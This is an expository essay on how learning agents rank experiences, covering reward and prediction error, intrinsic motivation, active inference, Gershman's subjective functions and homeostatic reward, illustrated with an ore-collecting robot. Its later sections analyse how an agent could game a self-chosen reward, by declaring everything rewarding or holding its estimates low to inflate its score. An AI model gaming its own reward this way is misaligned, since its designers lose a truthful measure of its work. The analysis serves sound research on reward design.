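# Intrinsic value measures for ranking experiences in learning agents

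## Reward, value and the ranking of experiences

An intrinsic value measure is a rule built into a learning agent that scores or ranks the agent's experiences by how they bear on its goals. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a program. An experience here is a period of interaction with its surroundings, including what the agent observed, what it did and what followed. Neuroscientists study these measures to learn what teaches an animal to repeat one action and drop another. Engineers study them because a learning program needs some number to increase. The measures also matter to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting machines to pursue the aims their designers intend, because a machine can increase the number without achieving what its designers wanted.

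An agent that starts with no preferences about most things and learns what to seek and avoid needs a way to judge which of two experiences was better. At first it can't use what it has learned, because it has learned nothing yet. Later it can, but only because something scored the earlier experiences it learned from.

The standard way to rank an agent's experiences comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that improve by trial and error. At every step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total.

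### A robot that collects ore

A small robot gathers ore on open ground. It runs on a battery, and its electronics fail above a certain temperature. The robot's *state* is the description of its situation used to choose an action, including its location, charge, temperature and the ore it carries. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A designer wrote the formula that produces the robot's reward, and evolution did the equivalent for animals. Reward that is fixed in advance in this way, rather than learned during the agent's life, is *primary reward*.

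The state should include internal readings, such as hunger or battery level, because the value of a place changes with them. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes an experiment by Mollenauer in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When tested well fed, they ran slower immediately, without first finding the food less rewarding. Similarly, a charger is worth a great deal to a robot with 5 per cent of its battery left and almost nothing to one that has just recharged.

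Rewards that lie far off usually count for less. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward *k* steps away counts at γ to the power *k* of its size. Adding up all the discounted rewards from some moment onwards gives the *return*. The *value function*, V, is the agent's learned estimate of the return that will follow from each state. On a fixed route with no chance in it, the correct values satisfy

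V(s) = R(s) + γV(s′)

where R(s) is the reward in state s and s′ is the state that comes next.

Suppose a robot's route has three stops: a ridge, a slope below it and the charger, where the trip ends. The charger gives a reward of 1 and the other stops give 0. With γ = 0.9, the charger has value 1, the slope has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the ridge has value 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The ridge and the slope have value only because they lead to the charger. A robot that has learned this will head for the slope. This tendency is one of its *learned values*, the things it has come to seek or avoid through experience, as distinct from the number 0.9 that the value function returns.

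(Some authors attach the reward to the move that brings the agent to the charger. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, do so, and on their bookkeeping the slope would have value 1 and the ridge 0.9. The difference is one of indexing.)

At first the robot has only guesses. It corrects them with the *prediction error*,

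δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the gap between the reward received plus the value now expected and the value expected before. The robot then adds a fraction α of this error to its old estimate, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. The fraction is usually small, since a single trip may be unrepresentative.

Suppose the robot correctly estimates the value of the charger at 1 but estimates the slope at only 0.5. When it moves from the slope to the charger, the slope gives no reward, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and with α = 0.5 the estimate for the slope rises to 0.7. On the next trip, the estimate for the ridge will move towards 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The effect of the charger spreads backwards along the route until the estimates settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1, after which δ is zero at every stop. If the charger later turns out to be dead, the robot immediately gets δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

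Something very similar happens in brains. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, fitted the same two equations to recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, midbrain cells long linked to reward. The monkeys were learning to touch a lever when a light came on. Before training, the cells fired a burst when the monkey got its fruit juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine reward prediction error coding*, reports that most midbrain dopamine neurons in humans, monkeys and rodents signal this kind of error.

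The fit is impressive, but it doesn't answer the question about the two experiences, because the equations take the reward, r, as an input. Schultz and colleagues list what a neural system would need in order to compute the error, and the first item is access to a measure of reward value. They add that for engineered systems, design goals determine the equivalent of rewards and punishments. Barto also says that the usual mathematical theory takes the reward signal as given and does not address the processes that generate it. Prediction error explains how an agent uses a reward to update the values of the states that led up to it, but not how the reward itself is determined.

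That input can change how the robot ranks two trips. From the ridge it can go straight down to the charger, for a return of 0.81, or stop at an ore seam on the way, which delays the charger by one step. If the ore's reward is 0.3, the return from the longer trip is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.729 × 1, or about 1.0, and the detour ranks higher. If the ore's reward is 0.05, the return is about 0.77 and the direct trip ranks higher. The trips rank equally when the ore's reward is γ(1 − γ), which is 0.09 here. The learning rule does not determine whether the ore's reward should be above or below 0.09.

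The preference also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, the break-even reward for ore is 0.25. If the ore reward is 0.2, a robot with γ = 0.9 prefers the detour and one with γ = 0.5 prefers the direct trip, although the two have identical rewards and past experiences.

### Four jobs for a measure

The measure discussed so far is the reward, which is used to train the value function. More broadly, a measure is any rule that assigns numbers or ranks to experiences. It can have other uses, and the agent need not be trained to maximize it. Four uses recur in the literature.

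| Job | What the robot settles with it |
|---|---|
| Train the value function | How far to move its estimate for the slope after today's trip |
| Direct exploration | Whether to try the unmapped gully to the east |
| Choose which memories to learn from | Which of last month's trips to go over again while it recharges |
| Select goals | Whether to make for the charger, for shade or for ore |

There are good reasons to doubt that one score could do all four. Prediction error, for example, trains the value function well, but once the robot knows its route, the error at the charger is zero. A robot that selected its goals by prediction error would therefore stop choosing the charger just when it could reach it reliably, and its battery would run flat.

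Value, by contrast, is a sensible guide to goals but a poor one to memories, because a familiar trip to the charger may have a high value even when the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Conditioning experiments show that an agent learns little from an outcome it already expects. In one such result, known as blocking and cited by Schultz and colleagues, a rat first learns that a light comes before food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows as before. The rat still treats the light as a sign of food but learns nothing about the sound.

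Designers often encourage exploration by adding a bonus for states that are new to the agent. Ady and colleagues point out that an agent can receive this bonus only after it has observed the state, when the state is no longer new, so the bonus draws the agent back to somewhere it has already been. The bonus also shrinks with each visit, so the agent may use it up at the edge of an unexplored area and leave without going in. Ecoffet and colleagues named this failure detachment. Ady and colleagues also cite a finding by Yasui (2020) that methods that add a bonus to the value function tended to explore much more effectively than methods that add it to the reward.

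Surprise can be a signal for learning or a motive for acting, and the two are especially easy to confuse. Many learning rules make an adjustment whenever an outcome differs from what was expected, and Barto warns against taking this for a motive. A robot, for example, could correct its map after every surprise without ever seeking surprises out. The psychologist Tolman held that animals learn maps of their surroundings more or less all the time, whatever they want. Berlyne, who studied curiosity, made the stronger claim that surprise engages an animal's motivation.

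A single signal may do more than one of the four jobs. In the models that Schultz and colleagues review, for example, the dopamine signal both changes the strength of connections between neurons and influences the choice of action. Distinguishing the jobs helps clarify what a proposed measure is for, but it doesn't prove that each job has its own mechanism.

The word "goal" is also ambiguous. Ady and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning researchers use it both for the maximization of return and for particular accomplishments, such as getting to the refrigerator. The robot has one goal in the first sense and several in the second. Barto notes that an agent may contain several optimizing components with different objectives, and that it then needs a mechanism to arbitrate between them. If all the objectives feed into a single reward, the designer has already arbitrated between them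 by deciding how much ore, heat and charge each count toward it.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Writers on motivation divide rewards into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they disagree on where to draw the line. Psychologists base the distinction on people's reasons for acting. People are extrinsically motivated when they do something for a prize, a grade or a wage, and intrinsically motivated when they do it because they find it interesting or enjoyable.

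Machine learning researchers use "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" differently. As Ady and colleagues explain, extrinsic reward is part of the problem the agent is given, and the designer of the learning algorithm can't change it. Intrinsic reward is part of the algorithm, and the designer either adds it to the extrinsic reward or trains the agent on it alone. For the robot, payment per kilo of ore would be extrinsic, and a bonus its programmer adds for covering unmapped ground would be intrinsic.

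Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that all reward signals arise inside the agent, so extrinsic and intrinsic reward cannot be distinguished by whether they come from outside or inside it. Tasty food is an object in the world, but the animal's brain produces the reward signal in response to it, and that signal depends on how full the animal already is. Curiosity likewise depends on both an outside event and how well the animal could predict it.

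Barto adds that the "agent" of the theory is only the component that learns from reward, not the whole animal. Everything else counts as its environment, including the part of the nervous system that turns events into reward signals. In the robot, the battery gauge and the few lines of code that convert its reading into a number are part of the learner's environment, even though they are inside the casing.

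Some rewards for exploring and handling things seem to be primary, like the reward for eating. Psychologists call reward learned by association secondary reward, and it is the animal counterpart of the value the robot learns to place on the slope. If exploring were a secondary reward, an animal would like it because it has led to food. The evidence Barto reviews goes against this explanation. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to form the association. Secondary reward also fades unless primary reward keeps following it, while the chance to explore stays rewarding without primary reward. Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food or water on offer.

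Barto concludes that the distinction is a continuum with no clean division, and that it depends on how directly the rewarded behaviour bears on evolutionary success. In *On what motivates us*, a review written with psychiatric illness in mind, Morris, Grehl and colleagues (2022) describe the two kinds of behaviour as computationally similar and note that there is no clear consensus.

A workable convention is to classify reward by what goes into its calculation. Reward is intrinsic if a rule computes it from the agent's own state or learning, and extrinsic if it is given for a task set by someone outside the agent. This makes the robot's reward for recharging intrinsic, although the nearest animal counterpart, eating, lies close to the extrinsic end of Barto's continuum. The label makes little difference to learning, because the prediction error has a single reward term, r, and the update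 is the same whatever the source of r.

### An agent's own values and other people's

The phrase "value learning" covers two different problems. In one, an agent acquires values of its own, as the robot on the ridge does when it learns from rewards to seek the slope and perhaps to avoid the midday sun. Other people's wishes affect those values only through the designer who wrote the reward.

A machine that learns what humans value is estimating a fact about someone else. It might watch a mine manager reject low-grade ore, or ask her to compare two loads, and infer what she wants. The estimate can be right or wrong, and she can correct it. But the estimate alone doesn't make the machine act. For example, a robot could always correctly predict that the manager will have tea at four, yet have no tendency to bring it.

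A designer faces both problems at once when using the inferred preferences as the reward. Mistakes about the manager's preferences then affect what the robot learns to seek. The robot also has a battery and a temperature limit, and the manager may never have expressed a view on either, so the designer still needs a rule for weighing them against the ore.

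## Whether a learning agent needs a built-in measure

The designer of the ore robot has so far written its reward by hand. Researchers disagree about whether every learning agent needs a built-in measure of this kind, partly because "need" can mean three different things.

The *necessity claim* is that an agent with no measure at all can't acquire values. The *advantage claim* is that values may arise without a measure, but they arise sooner, or serve the agent's goals better, with one. The *explicit-number claim* is that the agent must compute its measure as a number during its life, as the robot does when it converts a battery reading into a reward.

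An agent can treat some outcomes as worse than others without computing a number to rank them. For example, a newborn animal that flees from large moving shapes may do so only because of the way its nerves connect.

### Learning with no reward

The simplest argument for the necessity claim is mathematical. When chance affects what happens next, the value equation averages over the possible next states:

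V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

where P(s′|s) is the probability that s′ follows s. Suppose that the reward is zero in every state, and let M be the size of the largest value, ignoring its sign. Each value is then γ times an average of values, so none can be larger in size than γM. But M is itself the size of one of the values, so M can't be larger than γM either. With γ below 1, this is possible only if M is zero. Every state therefore has value zero, and the robot has no reason to prefer the slope to the gully.

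Starting guesses don't help for long. Suppose there is no reward, γ = 0.9, and the robot begins with an estimate of 0.5 for every state on a circular route. If it fully corrects every estimate on each pass, the estimates fall to 0.45, then to 0.405, and so on towards zero. A reward that is the same everywhere doesn't help either. With a reward of 1 at every step and the same γ, a robot that never stops running gives every state a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the values still give it no basis for preferring one state to another.

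Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) simulated the zero-reward case in *Active inference*. They used a version of the game FrozenLake in which an agent searches a nine-square grid for a Frisbee and can fall into a hole. Each attempt ended when the agent reached the Frisbee, fell into the hole or had made 15 moves, and reaching the Frisbee scored 100. An agent was tested using Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from prediction errors. With all rewards set to zero, it moved in a circle until its moves ran out and scored 0.

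Two other agents, which tracked their uncertainty about the lake, averaged about 40 and 44 in the same condition. They kept exploring, so they sometimes found the Frisbee, but nothing made them prefer it to the hole. When the researchers penalised the hole and still gave no reward for the Frisbee, all three agents learned to avoid the hole but not to look for the Frisbee.

The mathematical argument is sound, but it shows only that an agent that learns values from reward needs a reward that differs between states. An agent might instead get its preferences from its wiring, from other people's behaviour or from beliefs that it started with. A robot with no reward could also learn a good map of its surroundings, though it would have no use for it.

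### Reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and bluff about the hiding places so that others don't steal them. Maximising this one simple reward in a complicated forest would therefore require perception, motor control, memory and social intelligence.

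"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go, as its main example from engineering. Its reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned them together and found new opening sequences.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it shows only that reward is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Silver and colleagues come closer to claiming that reward is necessary when they write that learning from long or endless streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback on progress. They also consider several alternatives to reward and find each inadequate by itself. For instance, an agent that only learns to predict its observations has no principle for choosing actions.

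One of Silver and colleagues' examples counts against the explicit-number claim. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn, so it must be born with the necessary knowledge. They treat this knowledge as something that evolution or a designer builds into a reward-maximising agent. Even if they are right, the gazelle needs no reward signal to run the first time.

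The hypothesis is about how intelligence "can be understood", and Silver and colleagues grant that, in principle, one can choose a reward to fit any behaviour. A robot that always turns left maximises a reward for left turns, whether or not anything inside it computes that reward. If having a reward means only that an observer could write one down, the necessity claim is true of every agent but uninformative. To be worth arguing about, the claim has to concern something in the agent or its history that actually ranks experiences.

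The hypothesis is also mainly about abilities, not values. Silver and colleagues suggest that intelligence would emerge under many different rewards. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help or set up a company. If they are right, designers needn't choose the reward carefully when all they want is intelligence. But a pebble collector and a robot that looks after its battery could be equally clever, so a designer who cares what the agent will use its intelligence for still has reason to choose carefully.

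Most published replies dispute that reward is enough. *Reward is not enough* (2022) concludes that reward maximisation neither explains the observations nor helps as an intellectual framework. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to using a single number where objectives conflict. A related debate concerns the older "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions goals must meet for this to be true, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it excludes goals that an agent can't compare with one another. These objections are to a particular kind of measure, since an agent with several separate scores, or with a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided, still has a measure.

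### Motives without expected benefit

In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, Sloman (2009) challenges the need for a built-in measure more directly. He argues that a mechanism can create a motive without computing any benefit the agent can expect from acting on it.

The ore robot could have a mechanism like this. Suppose its designer adds a rule that whenever an unfamiliar object comes into view, the robot adopts the goal of touching it. The rule checks a condition and adds a goal to a list, without estimating what touching the object will bring. It may still be useful, because a robot that touches things learns which ones roll and which are fixed to the ground. The designer may have added the rule for that reason, and natural selection could favour a similar one in an animal. But the robot doesn't represent this benefit, which explains only why the rule exists.

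Behaviour alone often can't show which kind of motive is at work. Barto treats the monkeys that worked at puzzles without food as evidence that some exploration is rewarding in itself. But the monkeys might equally have had a mechanism that gave them the goal of handling the puzzle without assigning any reward to it. A better test is whether an animal will learn something new for the sake of the activity. If it learns to press a lever because this opens a window onto something interesting, then looking through the window trains its behaviour as food would.

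A robot built entirely from such rules would soon have conflicting goals. A low battery might trigger the goal of recharging at the same moment that a strange stone triggers the goal of touching it. The designer could resolve the conflict with a fixed order in which recharging always comes before touching. This order needs no arithmetic, but it is still a ranking of outcomes built into the robot's architecture.

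Learning also introduces a measure. To get better at touching objects, the robot has to register whether an attempt succeeded. "Touched" and "not touched" are the two values of a measure, and once a learning rule uses them to strengthen whatever worked, they function as a reward. Sloman's argument therefore seems right about where motives can come from, and it refutes the explicit-number claim as a general claim about motivation. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that a *learning* agent needs some way to tell better outcomes from worse ones.

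Using the word "reward" to account for behaviour can explain too little. Saying that an agent explores because exploring is rewarding leaves the underlying process unexplained unless someone can say what produces the reward. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, make a similar complaint about psychology, where researchers often cite a motive as the cause of behaviour without explaining the processes behind it.

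### Copying people

An agent can also acquire preferences by imitation. In behavioural cloning, the designer records what a teacher did in each situation and trains the agent to do the same, without telling it whether the results were good.

Suppose that human operators drove the ore robot 100 times from the same fork. They went to the charger 70 times and blundered into the gully 30 times. The usual training method adjusts *p*, the probability that the robot heads for the charger, to minimise the average loss

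L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so a robot trained this way will go into the gully on three trips out of ten, no matter how much the operators regretted going there. The loss is an explicit number, but it ranks predictions of the operators' behaviour and contains no information about which destination was better.

Pretraining on human text works similarly. A language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Given the words "the battery was almost flat, so they", it will probably continue with something about finding a charger, because people who write such sentences usually want their batteries charged. The model can pick up many human preferences this way, although nothing in its training scores a flat battery as bad.

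In both cases the ranking of outcomes is in the data. If the operators had driven at random, the robot would have learned to drive at random and been just as successful, as measured by its loss. Imitation therefore refutes the explicit-number claim, at least where the number is supposed to score outcomes. It doesn't refute the necessity claim, because other agents had already ranked the outcomes using measures of their own. Whoever chose the recordings may have added to that ranking by leaving out the worst drivers.

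Silver and colleagues describe two limits of learning by copying. Other agents sometimes behave in ways the learner should avoid, and a learner that only copies can't tell which behaviors those are. Recorded data also tend to help only with problems that the data already largely solve. In their example, a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

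They wrote this in 2021, and models trained on human text have since become much more capable. But developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, so the leading models are poor evidence of how capable a model can become by copying human text without a reward.

### Preferences written in as beliefs

Active inference, a theory of behaviour in brains and machines associated especially with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate reward signal. The agent has a model of how its situation produces its observations, and it acts to get observations that are likely under its model. Its preferences are part of this model. A robot that prefers to be charged starts with a belief, called a prior, that it will be charged, so an empty battery would be a surprise, which the robot acts to avoid. Surprise is defined as −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability of observation *o*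 under the model.

*What is value* (2012) shows how prior beliefs of this sort can replace the cost functions used in engineering, then discusses where those beliefs come from. The advantage claimed in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (2015) is that information and preferred outcomes are valued on the same scale, so an agent can weigh finding something out against getting what it wants.

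Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give the mathematics for an agent that can see exactly what state it is in. Applied to the final state of a plan, their score is

G = Σ Q(s) log [Q(s) / C(s)]

Here Q(s) is the probability that the plan ends in state *s*, and C(s) is the probability of that state in the agent's preferred distribution. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G. If the agent can't observe its state directly, a further term raises G for plans that lead to uninformative observations, which makes the agent explore.

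Matching a distribution is different from maximising a reward. Suppose the robot's preferred distribution assigns probability 0.9 to the charger and 0.1 to the gully. A safe plan always ends at the charger, and a risky one ends in the gully one time in ten. The risky plan matches the preferred distribution exactly, so its G is 0, while the safe plan has G = log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. The robot chooses the risky plan because its G is lower. If the designer changes the preferences to 0.99 and 0.01, G becomes about 0.14 for the risky plan and 0.01 for the safe one, and the robot chooses the safe plan.

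Da Costa and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree when the preferred distribution is concentrated entirely on the paths that earn the most reward. Even then, standard active inference is sure to find the best actions only when it plans one step ahead. A version that reasons recursively about future decisions can do so over any finite number of steps.

The preferred distribution ranks outcomes. In the FrozenLake experiments, Sajid and colleagues gave the Frisbee a log preference of 4 and the hole one of −4, so the agent expected the Frisbee about 3,000 times as strongly as the hole. They acknowledge that one could read a reward function as a log preference, or the reverse. They also compared the active inference agent with a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. Both agents kept probabilities over how the lake worked, and when the preferences were set to copy a reward for reaching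 the Frisbee, they scored within half a point of each other out of 100.

Other work supports this reading. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (December 2025) shows that under certain assumptions active inference yields the same policy as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a variant that also encourages the agent to vary its actions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats the reduction of surprise as an internal reward. Active inference with designer-written preferences therefore fits the necessity claim. It also largely fits the explicit-number claim, since the agent computes G when it compares plans. The remaining dispute is about the form of the measure.

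Sajid and colleagues argue that the form matters, because designers find reward functions hard to write and preferences avoid the problem. But a designer who can't say how much reward the robot should get for ore will probably have as much trouble saying how strongly it should expect to find some. Preferences are also difficult to use in practice. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), builders of artificial systems have rarely specified preferences over observations, because agents have trouble matching them when each observation contains many numbers, as a camera image does.

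When the researchers swapped the Frisbee and the hole partway through, the active inference agent recovered after a single attempt, while the reinforcement learners took about 40 the first time. The agent's world model already included both layouts, so it only had to infer which one now applied. The researchers accept that a Bayesian reinforcement learner with a similar model might have done as well, so the result isn't clear support for one kind of measure over another.

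The claim that a learning agent needs a built-in measure is harder to defend when the designer doesn't favor any outcome. Sajid and colleagues gave an agent equal preferences for every outcome and let it adjust them based on its experience. Some agents repeatedly fell into the hole, came to prefer it and then sought it out. Others found the Frisbee by chance and came to prefer that. In another run, the agent also had to learn how the lake worked, and after five attempts it was going straight to the hole.

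The agent updates its preferences by counting outcomes. Suppose the ore robot starts with one count each for the charger, the gully and the shade, so each has a preference of 1/3. If its next five trips all end in the gully, the gully's count rises to 6 out of 8, and its preference to 0.75. The robot now plans its trips to end in the gully.

These agents acquired values without anyone telling them which outcomes were good. If a measure must reflect the agent's important goals, the claim that a learning agent needs a built-in measure is false. In the broader sense, these agents did have a measure, because their designer built in the counting rule, which ranks outcomes by how often they have occurred.

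Sajid and colleagues count an agent as successful if it settles into consistent behaviour and persists over time, so they don't regard the hole-seeking agents as failures. In the simulation, a fall merely ended the attempt, but a real robot might not survive repeated falls into a gully. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the advantage claim if we judge the hole-seeking agent by some standard other than its own, by which it does very well.

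### Agents that choose their own goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent should choose its own reward function. At the lower level, the agent pursues a goal, such as reaching a particular place, and receives a reward of 1 when it is there and 0 otherwise. At the upper level, it chooses which goal to pursue next using a score called a *subjective function*, which depends on the agent's own condition as well as on the world.

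Value would be a bad choice for this score, because the agent would keep going back to the nearest goal that it could reach. Gershman suggests using the *expected prediction error*, U, which is the discounted sum of the prediction errors that the agent can expect on the way to the goal:

U(s₀) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

To simplify this, write V for the true value of pursuing the goal with the agent's present policy and V̂ for the agent's estimate of it. Each error is δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ). The rewards in the sum add up to V(s₀), by the definition of value. The estimates add up to

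[γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)] + [γ²V̂(s₂) − γV̂(s₁)] + [γ³V̂(s₃) − γ²V̂(s₂)] + …

in which every term except −V̂(s₀) cancels with a neighbour. If V̂ is bounded, the term left over at the far end shrinks to nothing, and the result is

U(s₀) = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

The cancellation works only if V̂ stays the same throughout the sum. Gershman therefore assumes that the agent freezes its estimates, or changes them slowly, while it computes the errors.

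Suppose the robot's estimates along its route to the charger are 0.3 for the ridge, 0.5 for the slope and 1 for the charger. The errors are 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15 at the ridge, 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 at the slope and 0 at the charger. Their discounted sum is 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.51, which equals the true value of the ridge, 0.81, minus the estimate, 0.3. Once the robot has learned the correct value, U is zero and the robot no longer favors the charger as a goal. A goal that the robot can't reach also scores zero if the robot knows this. The highest scores go to goals that it can reach but doesn't yet expect to.

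Gershman gives five criteria for a good subjective function:

- It should lead the agent to cover a wide range of goals, without cycling among a few of them.
- It should widen that range efficiently, by favouring goals within reach and moving on when the agent achieves them.
- It should reuse computations that the agent already performs.
- It should be hard for the agent to game by deceiving itself.
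- It should be robust to design choices about what the state includes, such as hunger.

Gershman claims that U meets all five requirements. It does well on the first two, for the reasons just given. It also partly meets the requirement to reuse computations, because the agent already calculates prediction errors. But the agent doesn't know V, only its best estimate, V̂, so it needs another way to predict where its estimates are too low. Gershman cites an algorithm by Parker and Sheppard that learns to predict errors for each action, and he says that his own framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

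He gives no separate argument for robustness to the choice of state, and there is reason to doubt it. Suppose the robot's state includes its exact charge and the robot keeps a separate estimate for every state. Being at the charger with 50 per cent charge and being there with 51 per cent are then different goals, and the robot could master one and still find the other attractive. If the designer left charge out of the state, they would be a single goal, and the robot would lose interest in it much sooner.

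The claim about self-deception is the most important, since an agent that can choose its own rewards might declare everything rewarding. Gershman replies that this would drive U to zero, which is true in the long run. With a reward of 1 in every state and γ = 0.9, every state has value 10, and once V̂ has also reached 10 the difference is zero. But if V̂ starts at 0, then U starts at 10, far more than the robot can get from any trip that ends on arrival if it doesn't choose its own rewards. If it could also raise the reward whenever its estimates caught up, U would never settle at zero.

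Gershman's basic setup prevents this by allowing a reward at only one goal state, a restriction that doesn't depend on U. He says the framework extends easily to richer reward functions, but some of those would allow the problem again.

An agent could also cheat by keeping its estimates low. Gershman answers that an agent that inflated its errors, for example by learning slowly, would lose value. This holds if the agent navigates by the same estimates, but an agent that steers by a separate policy that already works would lose nothing. A robot that held its estimate for the ridge at 0.3 and kept driving the correct route would get U = 0.51 on every trip, while a robot that updated its estimate would end up with zero.

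The problem gets worse in the version of the theory meant for agents that have learned nearly everything. There, Gershman combines value and expected prediction error with a weight α:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

This gives the agent a reason to return to goals it has already mastered. With α = 0.2, the trip from the ridge to the charger keeps a score of 0.2 × 0.81 ≈ 0.16. But a world in which everything is rewarding permanently keeps a score of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and no honest trip can score more than 1. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α, which may determine how susceptible they are to self-deception. So the resistance to self-deception he claims depends on α and on preventing the agent from changing its own estimates and the size of its rewards.

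Gershman notes that when other researchers let a system learn its own loss function, they usually judge the result by performance on an external task, so that the system can't just give every output the highest reward. He doesn't consider such losses truly subjective. That seems correct, and it suggests that the external evaluation prevented the learned losses from becoming trivial.

The theory has some support as an account of human behaviour. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz, children entered a room with pencils fixed to the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump. Most took an easy pencil when told to fetch one, but they tended to jump when invited to play a game of getting the pencil. Gershman's explanation is that children who choose their own goals prefer those whose outcomes they can't yet predict well.

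Other evidence is less decisive. People often avoid information that might disappoint them, and pigeons will give up half their food for lights that tell them early whether food is coming. The theory can explain the people's behavior if they overestimate value and the pigeons' behavior if they underestimate it. Without an independent measurement of those estimates, the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily.

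The proposal still needs a built-in measure. The agent chooses its goals, but not U, the discount factor, or α. Gershman points out that one can always rewrite his two-level problem as an ordinary one-level problem with a larger state. If the agent could also choose between U and some other score, it would need a rule for choosing, and the designer would have to supply that rule or leave the choice to chance.

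The proposal removes the built-in list of things worth seeking, which is a serious loss for a robot with a battery. A robot that chooses its goals by prediction error abandons a charger that it can reach reliably. Adding value to the score doesn't help enough. Suppose the charge is down to 5 per cent, and a spot in the gully has a true value of 0.5 and an estimated value of 0. With α = 0.2, the gully scores 0.5 and the charger 0.16, so the robot sets off for the gully. Every goal gives the same reward of 1 on arrival, however low the battery is. To send the robot to the charger, the designer would have to make the reward depend on the charge and decide how much a unit of charge is worth.

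## Turning needs and priorities into a score

One possible formula for a reward that depends on the robot's battery comes from physiology. An animal's body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other variables close to preferred levels, a process called homeostasis. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) derives primary reward from this process. Each variable's preferred level is its *set point*, and the *drive*, D, measures how far the animal is from all its set points combined.

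### Reward as a fall in drive

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the ore robot has a single need, charge, and its drive is the square of its deficit. When the deficit falls from 5 units to 4, the drive falls from 25 to 16 and the reward is 9. When the deficit falls from 2 to 1, the drive falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3, a third as much for the same unit of charge. At the set point, one more unit gives a reward of −1 because it takes the robot past its preferred level.

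Squaring the deficit also makes the robot avoid risk. With a deficit of 5, a charger that always supplies one unit gives a reward of 9. A charger that supplies two units half the time and nothing otherwise gives a reward of 16 or 0, an average of 8. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents likewise learned to prefer the less risky of two places with equal average payoffs.

The general formula covers several needs at once:

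D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of variable *i*, hᵢ* is its set point, and *n* and *m* control the shape of the curve. Keramati and Gutkin favour values with n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is still the squared deficit, but the reward for meeting one need now depends on the others. If the robot's temperature is at its set point, reducing the charge deficit from 2 to 1 still gives a reward of 3. If the robot is 3 units too hot, the same charge gives only √97 − √82, or about 0.8, while cooling by one unit gives about 4.2. A serious need therefore reduces the reward for meeting the others. This fits experiments that Keramati and Gutkin cite, in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

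Their main result connects this reward to stability. For any discount factor below 1, the policy that earns the most discounted reward is also the policy with the smallest discounted sum of drives. For an agent that acts in separate steps, the proof takes one line. Write Dₜ for the drive at step *t*, and add up the rewards:

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The robot can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping later drives low.

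Discounting is essential for the score to favor a robot that reduces its deficit directly over one that lets it grow first. Suppose one robot goes from a deficit of 5 straight to a deficit of 1 and stays there, while another lets its deficit rise to 9 before reducing it to 1. Without discounting, both earn 25 − 1 = 24, because the second robot's later reward cancels its earlier punishment. With γ = 0.9, the first still earns 24, but the second earns −56 + 0.9 × 80 = 16. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be why animals discount future rewards.

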